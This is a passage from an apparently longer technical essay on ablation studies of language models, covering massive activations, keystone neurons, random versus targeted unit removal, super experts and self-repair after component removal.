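Not every capable model depends on its massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set them to zero in a wide range of models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
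| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

They found no massive activations at all in OLMo-2-7B, and no clear sign that would tell in advance which models would fail.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch to test the effects of different design choices. With the usual arrangement of normalization, the largest activation was 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. Adding a second normalization step after each block reduced the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8. Another variant reduced it to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. Attention sinks remained about as common in both variants. The extreme values are therefore a by-product of a particular design and are not necessary for good language modelling. Searching these models for critical units would show whether they still fail when a few units are removed.

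### Random and targeted removal

The 2018 experiments removed units in random order, which measures how much a network depends on its units on average. A search for critical units measures the worst case. The two can differ enormously. If an experimenter silences a random 1% of a model's units, the chance of hitting three particular ones is

$$0.01^3 = 10^{-6}$$

or one in a million. Ten random orders, the number Morcos and colleagues used, would raise it only to about one in 100,000. For larger fractions, the chances are:

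| Fraction of units removed | One particular unit | Three particular units | Seven particular units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.0001% | 10⁻¹²% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 21% |

If units are removed in random order and nothing else breaks first, a model that fails only when it loses all three units would keep working, on average, until three quarters of its units were gone. Its ablation area could therefore be large even though removing just those three units makes it fail. A single indispensable unit would show up more clearly, since half of all random orders remove it in the first half of the curve.

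Removing units at random did much less damage in the experiments. Qin and colleagues silenced up to 1,000 random units in three models with about 70 billion parameters, and perplexity rose only gradually. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, silencing 1,000 random outputs of the up-projection raised perplexity from 17.9 to an average of 113, with a standard deviation of 191 over 100 trials. The large standard deviation suggests that a few of the random selections caused most of the average increase.

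Ji and colleagues compared silencing selected neurons with silencing the same number of random ones. They looked for "keystone neurons", which stay highly active across four prompts on different kinds of task, and found 90 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Silencing these reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 71.3% to zero, and raised perplexity on web text from 11.8 to 522. Silencing 90 random neurons left accuracy at 70.6% and perplexity at 11.8. But in Qwen3-8B, silencing 126 random neurons lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 94.2% to 63.8%.

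Zero accuracy can also exaggerate the damage. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 25%, so a score of zero probably means the model gave no usable answers. Silencing the keystone neurons in Qwen3-8B reduced its scores on all four tests to zero but raised its perplexity only from 15.7 to 19.5.

The 2018 claim compares how networks that memorize and networks that generalize respond to the random removal of units. These results don't directly refute it, because the language models were not compared with models that memorize, and random removal mostly did them little harm. To test the claim, researchers could train small language models on either ordinary or scrambled text, then remove units from each model, both at random and by targeted search.

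The results do refute the stronger idea that a network which generalizes well has no indispensable units. The keystone neurons are clearer evidence than the massive activations, because the model needs their activations to vary from token to token. When Ji and colleagues replaced the keystone neurons' activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with averages over a response, accuracy was still zero on all four tests. For massive activations, one could object that the model needs only a constant in those channels, not any information.

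The pattern may extend to larger parts of a model. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial.

### Compensation after removal

Language models can also make up for lost components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed whole attention layers from a language model and measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the output. In its examples, a later attention layer contributed substantially more, partly making up for the loss, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The model was trained without dropout, so compensation can develop without it.

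*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much later parts of a model compensate when a single attention head is removed. If a head directly adds 2 points to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 1.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.8. Across a million tokens of text, this self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, and for heads in models of other sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete.

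Self-repair is another reason why ablating one component can understate its importance, because the experiment measures only the damage that remains after later layers have compensated. Self-repair may also help language models withstand random removal, provided that enough of the later layers are intact. It does not seem to work for critical units, possibly because removing them changes the input to every later layer, including the layers that would otherwise compensate.
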